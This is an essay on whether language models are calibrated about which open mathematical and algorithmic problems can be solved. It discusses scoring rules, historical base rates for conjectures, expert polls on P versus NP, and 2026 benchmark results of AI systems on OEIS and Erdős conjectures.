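# Are Language Models Calibrated About Which Open Research Problems Can Be Solved?

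## What it means for a judgment about an open problem to be calibrated

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no answer in the literature at a given date. Resolving one means proving or disproving a conjecture, or constructing the object the problem asks for. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, now resolve some open problems, and researchers also ask them which problems are worth attempting.

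A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so about 30% of the events it calls 30% likely should occur. A graph theorist might ask a model whether an old conjecture is worth a month of work and get the answer 30%. One outcome can't show whether that figure was right, but the outcomes of many such forecasts can show whether the model is calibrated. Checking this requires a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes. For open problems, the outcome has to be defined before either list can be made, because "can this be solved?" doesn't specify what to check.

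### Four questions in one

The 30% could be an answer to any of these:

1. Truth: is the conjecture true, or does the object exist?
2. Timing: will anyone, human or machine, resolve it by a given date?
3. Capability: can this model resolve it with a given budget?
4. Status: has somebody resolved it already?

The answers can be very different. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 3, 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow firmly holds that P ≠ NP and just as firmly that no proof will arrive in his lifetime "by man or machine". He likens using language models on the problem to having many cavemen try to reach the moon. His answer is close to yes on truth, close to no on timing and capability, and no on status. A model could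 therefore report his opinion correctly as "almost certainly" or "almost certainly not", depending on which question it was answering.

Recent results have changed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view of when P ≠ NP will be proved much more than his confidence that it is true. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) agrees with Fortnow about whether it is true and puts the probability at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, and added a point back when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. He said he had no idea when a proof would come, and that it might be the next day or in a year. A day later, after two more major results, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt "for the first time ever" that a proof "is not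 far".

The question of whether a known algorithm can be beaten splits up in the same way. The fastest possible method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω arithmetic operations, for some exponent ω. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident for decades that ω = 2, without what he considered a strong argument. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, matching an upper bound it had proved in October. Even a very able researcher who spent a month looking for a method with exponent 2 would have failed, because no such method exists.

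A model can get the status question wrong without misjudging any mathematics, because a problem may be solved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner in November 2026 at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed, was still several years off. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things and woke the next morning to news of a proof. A model with a cutoff in October 2026 will call the hypothesis open unless it searches the web.

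The graph theorist wants to know the conjecture's tractability, which is the probability that it will be resolved given a specified solver, amount of effort, and deadline. Here the solver is one person with one model, and the effort is a month. Without all three terms, the 30% can't be checked against an outcome.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose a model estimates its chance of resolving each of ten conjectures, with the same fixed budget for each, and then attempts them all. It gives two conjectures a 90% chance, four 70% and four 50%. It resolves the two at 90% and none of the others.

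The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2=\frac{2(0.9-1)^2+4(0.7-0)^2+4(0.5-0)^2}{10}=0.298$$

Lower is better and zero is perfect. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, so this model did worse than a shrug.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. Sort the forecasts into bands, take the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the fraction that succeeded, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

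$$\text{ECE}=0.2\,|0.9-1|+0.4\,|0.7-0|+0.4\,|0.5-0|=0.50$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank solved problems above unsolved ones. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly picked solved problem has a higher score than a randomly picked unsolved one, with ties counting one half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two solved conjectures and eight unsolved ones make 16 pairs, and the solved conjecture has the higher score in all 16, so the AUROC is 1. If one of the 90% conjectures had remained unsolved and one of the 70% conjectures had been solved instead, the count would be 13 out of 16, or 0.81.

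The model ranked the ten conjectures perfectly, but its probabilities were too high. They averaged 66%, while the predicted outcome occurred only 20% of the time. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear-cut version of this pattern in a model that attempted real conjectures.

Two other forecasters on the same ten conjectures make the contrast plainer.

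| Forecaster | The two that fell | The other eight | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, as stated | 90% | 70% or 50% | 0.298 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Base rate only | 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| Model, relabelled | 80% | 5% | 0.010 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

A base rate is the frequency of success in a class of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The forecaster in the middle row knows only that models of this kind resolve about a fifth of such conjectures, and gives each one a 20% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone choose a conjecture. In the last row, someone who has seen the model's record keeps its ranking of the conjectures but changes the probabilities. This can fix poor calibration when the ranking is good and there is a record to work from, but it can't make the 20% forecasts useful for choosing, because they rank every conjecture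 equally.

The Brier score rewards both virtues at once. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how models rate their own prospects on a task, separates them with a decomposition due to the statistician Allan Murphy:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{calibration error}-\text{resolution}+\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the success rate of the cases that received it. Resolution is the average squared distance of those success rates from the overall rate ȳ, so it is higher when the forecasts sort the cases into groups with very different success rates. The last term depends only on the outcomes and is 0.16 for all three rows. The base-rate forecaster scores 0 − 0 + 0.16, the relabelled model 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.16, and the model as stated 0.298 − 0.16 + 0.16. The two versions of the model have the same resolution, so their scores differ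 only because of calibration error.

Whether a model needs to be calibrated or only to rank problems correctly depends on the decision. If the graph theorist has ten conjectures and will certainly work on one of them, ranking is enough. But if they might spend the month on something else entirely, the probabilities also need to be accurate, because a model that assigns 70% to a conjecture with a 10% chance of being solved could lead them to waste the month.

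The value of ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bands. Pooling the same ten invented forecasts into a single band lowers it from 0.50 to 0.46. Khaitan and colleagues used five bands of equal width, while other studies use bands that hold equal numbers of forecasts, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little.

### Why open problems are hard to score

A weather forecaster sees an outcome every day, but a forecast about a conjecture may take decades to resolve. Leaving out a date is a worse problem than a long wait. A claim such as "Somebody will eventually settle this, one way or the other" can be confirmed but never refuted, so a forecaster who makes only such claims can never be shown to be wrong.

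A forecast with a deadline is easier to score, but it can be scored as correct even when its timing is far off. The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists three of his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, which holds that even approximate solutions to certain constraint puzzles are hard to compute. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and none came. In 2016 he expected one by 2026 and was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, thinking it would take ten to twenty years, and it came seven months later. That last forecast counts as correct if scored yes or no, but Gasarch calls it "right literally but wrong really", and it would have misled a student who relied on it to choose a thesis topic. Exposing the error would have required forecasts for several dates, such as one, five and twenty years out.

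Nobody can grade a probability that a conjecture is true until someone resolves the conjecture. The graded cases therefore all come from problems that proved to be solvable, which may differ from the problems that remain open.

A long record of failure doesn't settle much about whether a problem can be solved, either. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that colouring the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour takes between four and seven colours. Aubrey de Grey raised the lower bound to five in 2018 with a graph of 1,581 vertices. OpenAI raised it to six in 2026 by a different route, through colourings that satisfy a weak form of measurability. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had first assumed that a clever search had found a bigger graph. The decades of little progress were much stronger evidence about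 the methods people were using than about the problem itself.

A forecast of whether a model can resolve an open problem also has to specify a budget. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) ran language models on 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. With a budget of $50 per attempt, they resolved 147, or 30%. On a random 100 of the same conjectures, with $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44. A forecast of 30% could therefore be well calibrated at $50 and too low at $200. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention before, so the rates aren't evidence about famous problems.

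A base rate would be the natural starting point for these judgments if people could agree on the reference class. In June 2026 Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), also by Fortnow, pointed out that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which people had tried AI and seen no progress. It also described a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial conjectures of Paul Erdős, where AI had just succeeded, and the Clay Millennium problems, a short list of famous questions with a million-dollar prize on each. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved in November. Fortnow kept his forecast for P versus NP, arguing that the field has no good approach to it. A reader of his December post proposed a different class: problems that once looked hopeless but that people did solve, sometimes after centuries, such as Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres. The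 reader argued that if AI soon does centuries of research in months, being confident that P versus NP will stay open means being confident that humans would have failed to solve it for centuries. The two arguments reach very different conclusions because they start from different past cases. A model's probability also depends on a choice of reference class, which usually goes unstated.

Outcomes are also correlated. OpenAI's systems proved VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026, and determined the value of ω the next day. A forecaster who had underrated those systems was wrong on both for the same reason, so counting the two misses as independent would overstate the evidence about that forecaster.

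### Early work on what models know about themselves

Research on whether models can judge their own abilities began with questions that had answer keys. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, called P(IK). After training on trivia, these predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. On other kinds of tasks, they were often poorly calibrated, mostly because they were underconfident, and the AUROC fell to 0.61 when the task was to guess the last word of a passage. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to attach a confidence such as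 "61%" to its answers to addition and subtraction problems, and it stayed moderately calibrated on different kinds of arithmetic. They wrote that calibration would matter for open problems in science and mathematics, where nobody can look up the answer.

Later studies tested models on completing tasks rather than answering questions, and usually found overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models review finished attempts at 100 harder software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had succeeded on 22% of the tasks but estimated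 a success rate of 77%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, refitting the stated probabilities to the outcomes cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC of those estimates was only 0.58, which means the model could barely tell successful attempts from failed ones.

Every task in those studies had a known solution, but most of a model's training text about an open problem was written before anyone solved it. The corpus pessimism hypothesis is that models underestimate how tractable open problems are because their training text is full of failed attempts and warnings of difficulty. The corpus optimism hypothesis is that models overestimate how tractable these problems are because their training text reports successes, while most failures go unpublished.

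## How often open problems were solved and algorithms improved before AI

Judging whether a model is too pessimistic or too optimistic about open problems requires a historical record for comparison. Before AI systems proved many theorems, mathematicians settled roughly 1% of famous open conjectures a year. Computer scientists improved the standard algorithms somewhat more often, but very unevenly. Both rates depend on which problems people chose to record.

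### How long conjectures stay open

Averaging the time people took to solve conjectures underestimates how long conjectures stay open, because it leaves out those that are still unsolved. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The Heawood conjecture, about colouring maps on curved surfaces, took 78 years, from 1890 to 1968. The Burnside conjecture took 60 years, the Weil conjectures 24 and the Adams conjecture 8. The median of these four waits is 42 years.

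The Kaplan-Meier estimator deals with this. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and it counts each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it. At each waiting time *tᵢ* at which some conjecture fell, let *nᵢ* be the number that stayed open at least that long and *dᵢ* the number that fell. The estimated fraction still open after *t* years is the product

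$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose we add two invented conjectures to the four above, one open for 30 years so far and one for 100. All six stayed open until year 8, when one was settled, so the estimated share still open drops to 5/6. Another was settled at year 24, which lowers the share to 4/6. The 30-year-old conjecture then leaves the count because we don't know what happens to it after year 30, so three remain at year 60. One of those three was settled that year, which lowers the estimate by a third to 0.44. The median wait is now 60 years instead of 42.

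Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, applied this method to conjectures that the research project AI Impacts had collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely, and Bergal rounds the half-life to about 100. On an exponential curve, a conjecture has the same chance of falling each year however old it is. With a half-life of 100 years, that chance is

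$$1-2^{-1/100}=0.0069\ \text{per year},\qquad 1-2^{-10/100}=0.067\ \text{per decade}$$

or about 0.7% a year and 6.7% a decade. The unrounded half-life gives 5.8% a decade.

An earlier study, Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), gives a slightly higher rate. They dated 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been solved and 84 were open, and could not reject a constant rate of 1% a year, or 9.5% a decade. They describe this as an average wait of 100 years, whereas Bergal's 100 years is a half-life. Their half-life is only 69 years, because a few conjectures wait for centuries and pull the average up. Both studies drew on Wikipedia, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

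The worst problem with both is that they count only conjectures people remember as notable, and a conjecture often becomes notable by staying unproved for a long time. Suppose that of 100 new conjectures, 80 are easy, with a 10% chance each year of being resolved, and 20 are hard, with a 0.7% chance. About 8% are resolved in the first year. If only those still open after 20 years get an encyclopedia entry, about 27 qualify, most of them hard, and the yearly rate among them is 4%. No conjecture became harder, but the rate is lower because most of the easy ones were resolved before they could qualify. Hisano and Sornette found signs of this bias in their own data and thought conjectures resolved within a few years or decades were severely under-sampled.

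Bergal points out that the historical rate may also look too high, because people may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it. The number of mathematicians has changed too, so a rate averaged over centuries mixes periods with very different amounts of effort. Hisano and Sornette found that the stock of stated conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of world population. Neither dataset records effort. The 6.7% is the chance that anybody settles a notable conjecture in ten years, not the chance that one person with one model settles it in a month.

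Two forecasts based on this kind of data have since reached their deadline. In 2010 *New Scientist* used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to give P versus NP a roughly 50% chance of resolution by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41% and called the magazine's estimate optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. By the end of 2019 the problem was no closer to being solved, and Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, asked whether it had "outlasted the ability to estimate when".

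Their 41% looks too high even on their own model. They wrote that they had allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but 41% is what a constant 1% rate gives a conjecture posed in 1971, the year of P versus NP, with 53 years to fall:

$$1-e^{-0.01\times 53}=0.41$$

By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. If the chance of a solution is the same each year, only the remaining 12 years matter, and the probability of a solution in them is 11%. The model supports this estimate over the other, though one unresolved problem isn't enough to tell which was better calibrated.

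### How often a best-known algorithm improves

Progress on algorithms is better documented, because textbooks list the problems and papers date the improvements. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) sorted algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers into 113 families of methods for the same problem. They counted an improvement only when a new exact algorithm made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with input size, so a method that was merely twice as fast didn't count.

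Algorithm families averaged 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. Just under half saw little or no speed-up, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential one, whose running time rises much faster as the input grows. For inputs of a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year.

The "little or no speed-up" group can include families whose record was beaten. When a better exponential algorithm replaced an exponential one, Sherry and Thompson scored the effective gain as zero because the problem was still too large to compute. A theorist would count that as a new record, so the share of families whose best-known bound never fell is probably somewhat below half.

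Sherry and Thompson also estimated how often algorithm families moved between classes of running time from 1940 to 2019. A family whose best algorithm took about n³ steps had a 1.55% chance of moving to n² each year, or 14% each decade. The chance of moving from n² to n was 0.5% a year, or 5% a decade. These figures leave out small gains because the classes round upward, so an n^2.7 algorithm counts as n³. In October 2026, an Anthropic model supplied the key idea for solving 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, in n^1.9992 steps. This refuted a famous conjecture that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2, but the new algorithm would still count as n² in Sherry and Thompson's classes.

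The pace also varied by period. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families that already existed, and the share fell in later decades. One possible reason is that many algorithms could not be improved further. For example, the maximum subarray problem is to find the consecutive stretch of a list with the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took n³ time. Researchers cut this to n² and then n log n within two years, and to n in 1982. No algorithm can improve on n, because it has to read the whole list.

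*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Liu and others that about half the problems in a similar dataset already have algorithms with the best possible growth rate. The average rate of improvement is therefore a poor forecast for any particular problem. If 10% of all problem families see an improvement in the next decade, but half of all families can't be improved, the chance is 20% for those that can and zero for the rest. Before estimating the chance that someone will beat a known algorithm, a model should therefore look for a proof that no algorithm can do better (a matching lower bound).

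A lower bound holds only for a particular model of computation, though. OpenAI's proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4 covers circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide. Bill Gasarch noted on the blog Computational Complexity that nobody has a comparable bound for circuits that work on bits.

Without a proof that a bound is optimal, researchers rely on rougher signs. Gasarch considers whether the number is "pretty". He thought the old matrix multiplication exponent of 2.371177 was too ugly to be the final answer, and that 2.25 was a plausible one. He was right about both, but the test has failed elsewhere. In 1976 Christofides and Serdyukov independently found fast methods for planning a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and some researchers thought 1.5 was optimal. In 2020 three researchers lowered it by one part in 10^36. The n log n bound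 for multiplying integers also looked final. Schönhage and Strassen set it as a target in 1971 and others reached it in 2019, but an OpenAI system got very slightly below it in 2026.

### Three base rates for one conjecture

Suppose the graph theorist's conjecture says that some quantity grows like n^1.5, and the best upper bound so far is n^1.6. The conjecture has a short Wikipedia entry, a senior combinatorialist included it in a lecture on favourite problems, and every few years somebody lowers the upper bound a little. What is the chance of a result in the next ten years?

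As a notable conjecture, it gets Bergal's 6.7%. As a problem from a specialist's lecture, it does better. The combinatorialist Gil Kalai presented twenty problems at a conference in 2013, and by early 2026 roughly 30% of them had seen substantial progress or a full solution. Spread evenly over 13 years, that is

$$1-0.7^{10/13}=0.24\ \text{per decade}$$

The figure for complete solutions must be lower, since Kalai also counts progress. The twenty problems are also fairly well known. I know of no comparable record for the conjectures at the end of an ordinary paper, many of which nobody has seriously worked on.

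For a record in an active field, matrix multiplication offers a long history. Gasarch's list on Computational Complexity has five improvements by human researchers between Strassen's method of 1969 and the end of 2024. Five in 55 years is about 0.09 a year, so the chance of at least one in a decade is

$$1-e^{-10\times 5/55}=0.60$$

He warns that he may have missed some, and any he missed would push the figure up.

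| Reference class | Event counted | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Notable conjecture | Proof or disproof | 6.7% |
| Problem from a specialist's lecture | Solution or substantial progress | 24% |
| Record in an active field | Any better bound | 60% |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest. Some of that gap comes from the choice of past cases and some from a looser definition of success, and the two tend to change together. Success under the looser definition may also matter much less. For example, all the improvements to the matrix multiplication exponent from 1990 to 2024 together lowered it by about 0.005.

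Matrix multiplication belonged in both the first and third rows. At the end of 2024, the first row implied a 6.7% chance that someone would settle whether the exponent is 2 by the end of 2034, and the third implied a 60% chance of a better upper bound. Both happened in 2026. AI systems did the work, whereas every solver in the historical classes was human.

### What experts predicted

Gasarch polled researchers on P versus NP three times, and some of the dates they predicted for a resolution have now passed. The first poll (Gasarch, 2002) had 100 respondents, 79 of whom addressed when the problem would be resolved. Five expected a resolution by 2009 and another twelve in the 2010s, so 17 of the 79, or 22%, had been proved wrong by the start of 2020. Bergal's rate gives a notable conjecture a 12% chance of being resolved over those 18 years. A spread of individual guesses isn't a probability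 forecast, but if it were treated as one, the forecast would have been nearly twice the base rate.

By the third poll, more respondents also expected P versus NP to be resolved soon. The share expecting a resolution in the 2020s was 13% in the 2002 poll, 11% in 2012 and 22% in 2019, according to Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. The share expecting one before 2100 fell from 62% to 53% and then rose to 66%, which amazed Gasarch, who could think of little or no progress since 2012. Respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem were less likely than the rest to expect a resolution before 2100 (55% against 69%), but more likely to believe that P ≠ NP (99% against 87%).

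Some of the comments proved more accurate than the percentages. Ryan Krusinga expected artificial mathematicians to bring a resolution sooner than most people thought. Paul Beame thought it plausible that P ≠ NP but that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much stronger claim about the difficulty of logic puzzles, was false. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026.

Paul Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his problems, from a few dollars up to thousands. He generally offered more for problems he thought harder, though the amounts also reflected how much he wanted the answers. Endre Szemerédi earned $1,000 for a 1975 theorem on evenly spaced patterns in sets of whole numbers. Until 2014, no one had claimed the $10,000 Erdős offered for a problem about large gaps between primes. The prize amounts rank problems but don't give dates or probabilities, so they could have a good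 AUROC, but their calibration can't be measured.

In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published likelihoods for major open problems, including a 20% chance that P = NP. A reply on Stack Exchange quotes his warning that the values were "nothing too rigorous" and that the comparison between problems mattered more. Lance Fortnow thought the 20% should be close to zero.

Until then, experts had been much better at predicting what was true than when it would be proved. In the same 2018 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow recalled several surprising proofs, including one that a computer can quickly test whether a number is prime, but he wrote that the theorems themselves had "surprised no one". By his account, the field had not been badly wrong about what was true since the early 1990s.

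I found no systematic study that scores experts' forecasts on open problems. The closest thing is a note that Gasarch published on Computational Complexity on November 1, 2026, about two years after he wrote it. It gives his reasons for believing three widely held conjectures about the limits of algorithms: the 3SUM conjecture, a similar one about shortest paths in networks, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One reason he gave for each was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. AI systems had refuted all three in the month before he published the note. Counting the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI had proved, he scored himself "1-for-4". If he had put 90% on each of the four, his Brier score would have been 0.61, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by putting 50% on each.

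Four related conjectures are a tiny and probably biased sample. Fortnow explained why in his 2018 post. A single fast algorithm refutes a conjecture that none exists, but a proof of the conjecture has to rule out infinitely many algorithms. False conjectures of this type should therefore tend to be resolved first, while the true ones stay open and predictions about them can't yet be scored. Gasarch had put a version of this to respondents in his 2019 poll. He asked what they would believe if three trusted colleagues woke them at 3 a.m. to say that P versus NP had been resolved, but left without saying which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 17 would switch to P = NP, as would Gasarch himself.

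Experts were also slow to see what AI would do. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that the field was a long way from a system that could fill in the details of one of his informal proofs and verify it. In November 2026 he admitted on the blog Computational Complexity that he had failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves within five years. That month Gasarch wrote that after the October upper bound of 2.25 for matrix multiplication, he would have predicted either a further improvement or a long period without progress. It had never occurred to him that 2.25 would be proved optimal. Any probabilities he gave those two outcomes would have been miscalibrated, because he had left out the one that happened.

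This is the background to the disagreement between Fortnow and Scott Aaronson over how near a proof of P ≠ NP is. They once had quite different views of how long a proof would take. In the 2019 poll, Fortnow called the wait a Poisson process and said he would always answer "50 years in the future". Taken literally, that means a constant 2% chance each year, about three times Bergal's rate, and a 39% chance of a proof within 25 years. That is hard to reconcile with his present confidence that he won't live to see one.

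In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, written for an earlier round, Aaronson said he was unsure even of the logarithm of the number of years until a proof: "decades, centuries, millennia, who knows?" One way to quantify this is to spread belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that waits of 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 are equally likely. That gives a one-in-three chance of a proof within a century. If none came, the yearly chance would be about 0.2% after one century and about 0.1% after two. Under Fortnow's rule, by contrast, the yearly chance doesn't depend on how long the problem has been open.

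Aaronson now thinks a proof that P ≠ NP is not far off, and the dispute is over what two recent results imply about the problem. One is the proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic version, which according to Aaronson researchers had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. The other is the lower bound for matrix multiplication. Aaronson had never expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. If he was right, AI systems have already solved a problem nearly as hard as P versus NP.

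Fortnow thinks the algebraic results imply much less than that. He argues on the blog Computational Complexity that algebraic circuits could be far weaker than ordinary computation. For example, deciding whether a very simple logic circuit can ever output "true" is as hard as any problem in NP. The corresponding algebraic problem, deciding whether a circuit computes anything other than zero, has a fast randomised algorithm, which plugs in random numbers and checks whether the output is zero. So a method for proving that no small algebraic circuit can solve a problem may not work for ordinary programs.

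Some evidence from October supports him. OpenAI released hundreds of results that month, and Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, noticed that P ≠ NP and two other major conjectures about complexity classes were missing, "surely not for lack of trying". But VP ≠ VNP and the matrix lower bound arrived only seven weeks later, so failure to solve a problem in October was a poor guide to whether it would be solved even by November.

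## How many open problems AI systems solve when every attempt is counted

Historical rates for human solvers can't show how often an AI system succeeds. Announcements of solved problems can't either, because calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts. A lab that announces ten solutions may have tried 20 problems or 2,000. A calibrated model would put the chance that the lab's system solves a similar problem at 50% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

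*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Terence Tao's complaint, from a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that "successes are announced and failures are not." Tao added that labs often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what those attempts cost. They also don't publish their prompts, so readers can't tell whether, or how much, mathematicians on the project steered the search.

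The criticism applies to OpenAI's announcement on August 1, 2026 that an unreleased model had produced new results on ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took this as a price per problem and pointed out that there was no information on how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour is right and every failure also cost $2,000, the average cost per solution was about $100,000.

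### Two lists fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid this by choosing a list of problems before running any model and reporting every attempt. The research group Epoch AI has done this twice with conjectures written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A model resolves a conjecture by submitting a Lean proof of it or of its negation.

The larger list is OEIS Open, the set of integer-sequence conjectures. Its 30% at $50 each was the score of Claude Opus 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 22%. The 44% on a random hundred at $200 came from a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Adamczewski found that a tenfold rise in spending added about ten percentage points, so quadrupling the budget should add about six:

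$$10\times\log_{10}(200/50)=6.0$$

The newest models led the older ones by only a few points more. Luck may explain the rest of the gap, since a rate measured on 100 conjectures has a standard error of about five points. Adamczewski saw no plateau in the solve rate up to $200 per conjecture. If that trend continued, reaching 64% would cost about $20,000 per conjecture.

These rates are only a rough guide to other problems. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the conjectures, so a single method might settle many of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, which suggests that few people had looked at them. Some of the Lean statements probably don't match what the proposer intended, and Adamczewski expects these to be easier to resolve.

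FrontierMath Erdős is much harder. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on the site. He selected those that looked most difficult and interesting, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

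Two successes in 68 attempts is 3%, but with so few, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. At $300 an attempt, the run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per success.

That leaves 66 conjectures unresolved, but Adamczewski and Bloom write that 63 remain open. The 3% counts only the conjectures GPT-6 Astra resolved in one attempt for at most $300. The model resolved five across all its attempts, including later ones with bigger budgets and different settings. It disproved one of the extra three during the benchmark run itself, but the disproof cost $405 because the software had priced the model's usage at about half the real rate. Adamczewski and Bloom left that disproof out of the score, but the conjecture is no longer open.

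Even 63 is now out of date. One of the 68 conjectures is that the answer to the plane-colouring problem is exactly five, and OpenAI's lower bound of six has since ruled that out.

The repeated attempts also show how much the outcome depends on the problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It resolved a third in two attempts out of four, and the last two in one attempt out of three each. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and resolved none of them. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, of which the successful ones account for about $4,600. Anyone who could have identified those five conjectures beforehand would have saved nearly all the money, even without knowing the exact probabilities.

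### Who chose the problems

The gap between 3% on one list and 30 to 44% on the other comes mostly from differences between the problems. These rates belong to different models with different budgets, but three models ran on both lists, and all three scored lower on Bloom's despite having a larger budget there. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the OEIS conjectures at $50 and none of Bloom's problems at $300. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resolved 43% and 44% of the random hundred at $200 and none of Bloom's at $300.

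Human judgments of difficulty therefore seem to help predict what AI can solve. It's less clear how much of the gap comes from Bloom's judgment. Mathematicians have studied most of the conjectures Bloom chose for decades, so the easy methods had already failed on them, while many OEIS conjectures had received little attention. A cleaner test would be to run the same models on a random sample of the nearly 590 open Erdős problems that Bloom did not choose.

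Requiring proofs in Lean may also lower the score on Bloom's list, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it. In an extreme case described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's proof about distances between points in the plane filled 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the standard library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. Conjectures about integer sequences depend less on such theorems.

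Tsoukalas and colleagues used a language model, Gemini, to choose the OEIS conjectures. They began with 2,649 open conjectures and prompted Gemini to select 500 that were interesting, neither trivial nor famous, and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". They then dropped eight for technical reasons. Gemini had therefore judged the tractability of thousands of open problems before anyone attempted the ones it selected.

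Models resolved 30% of the conjectures Gemini chose, but this doesn't show that Gemini can identify tractable problems, because nobody has reported a success rate for the 2,149 conjectures it rejected. If a model would resolve 30% of those too, Gemini's selection made no difference. If it would resolve only 5%, Gemini was very good at identifying tractable problems. Running a model on a random hundred of the rejected conjectures at $50 each would cost at most $5,000, plus the work of writing them in Lean, and could easily distinguish these two cases.

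### Problems with no solution, or with one already

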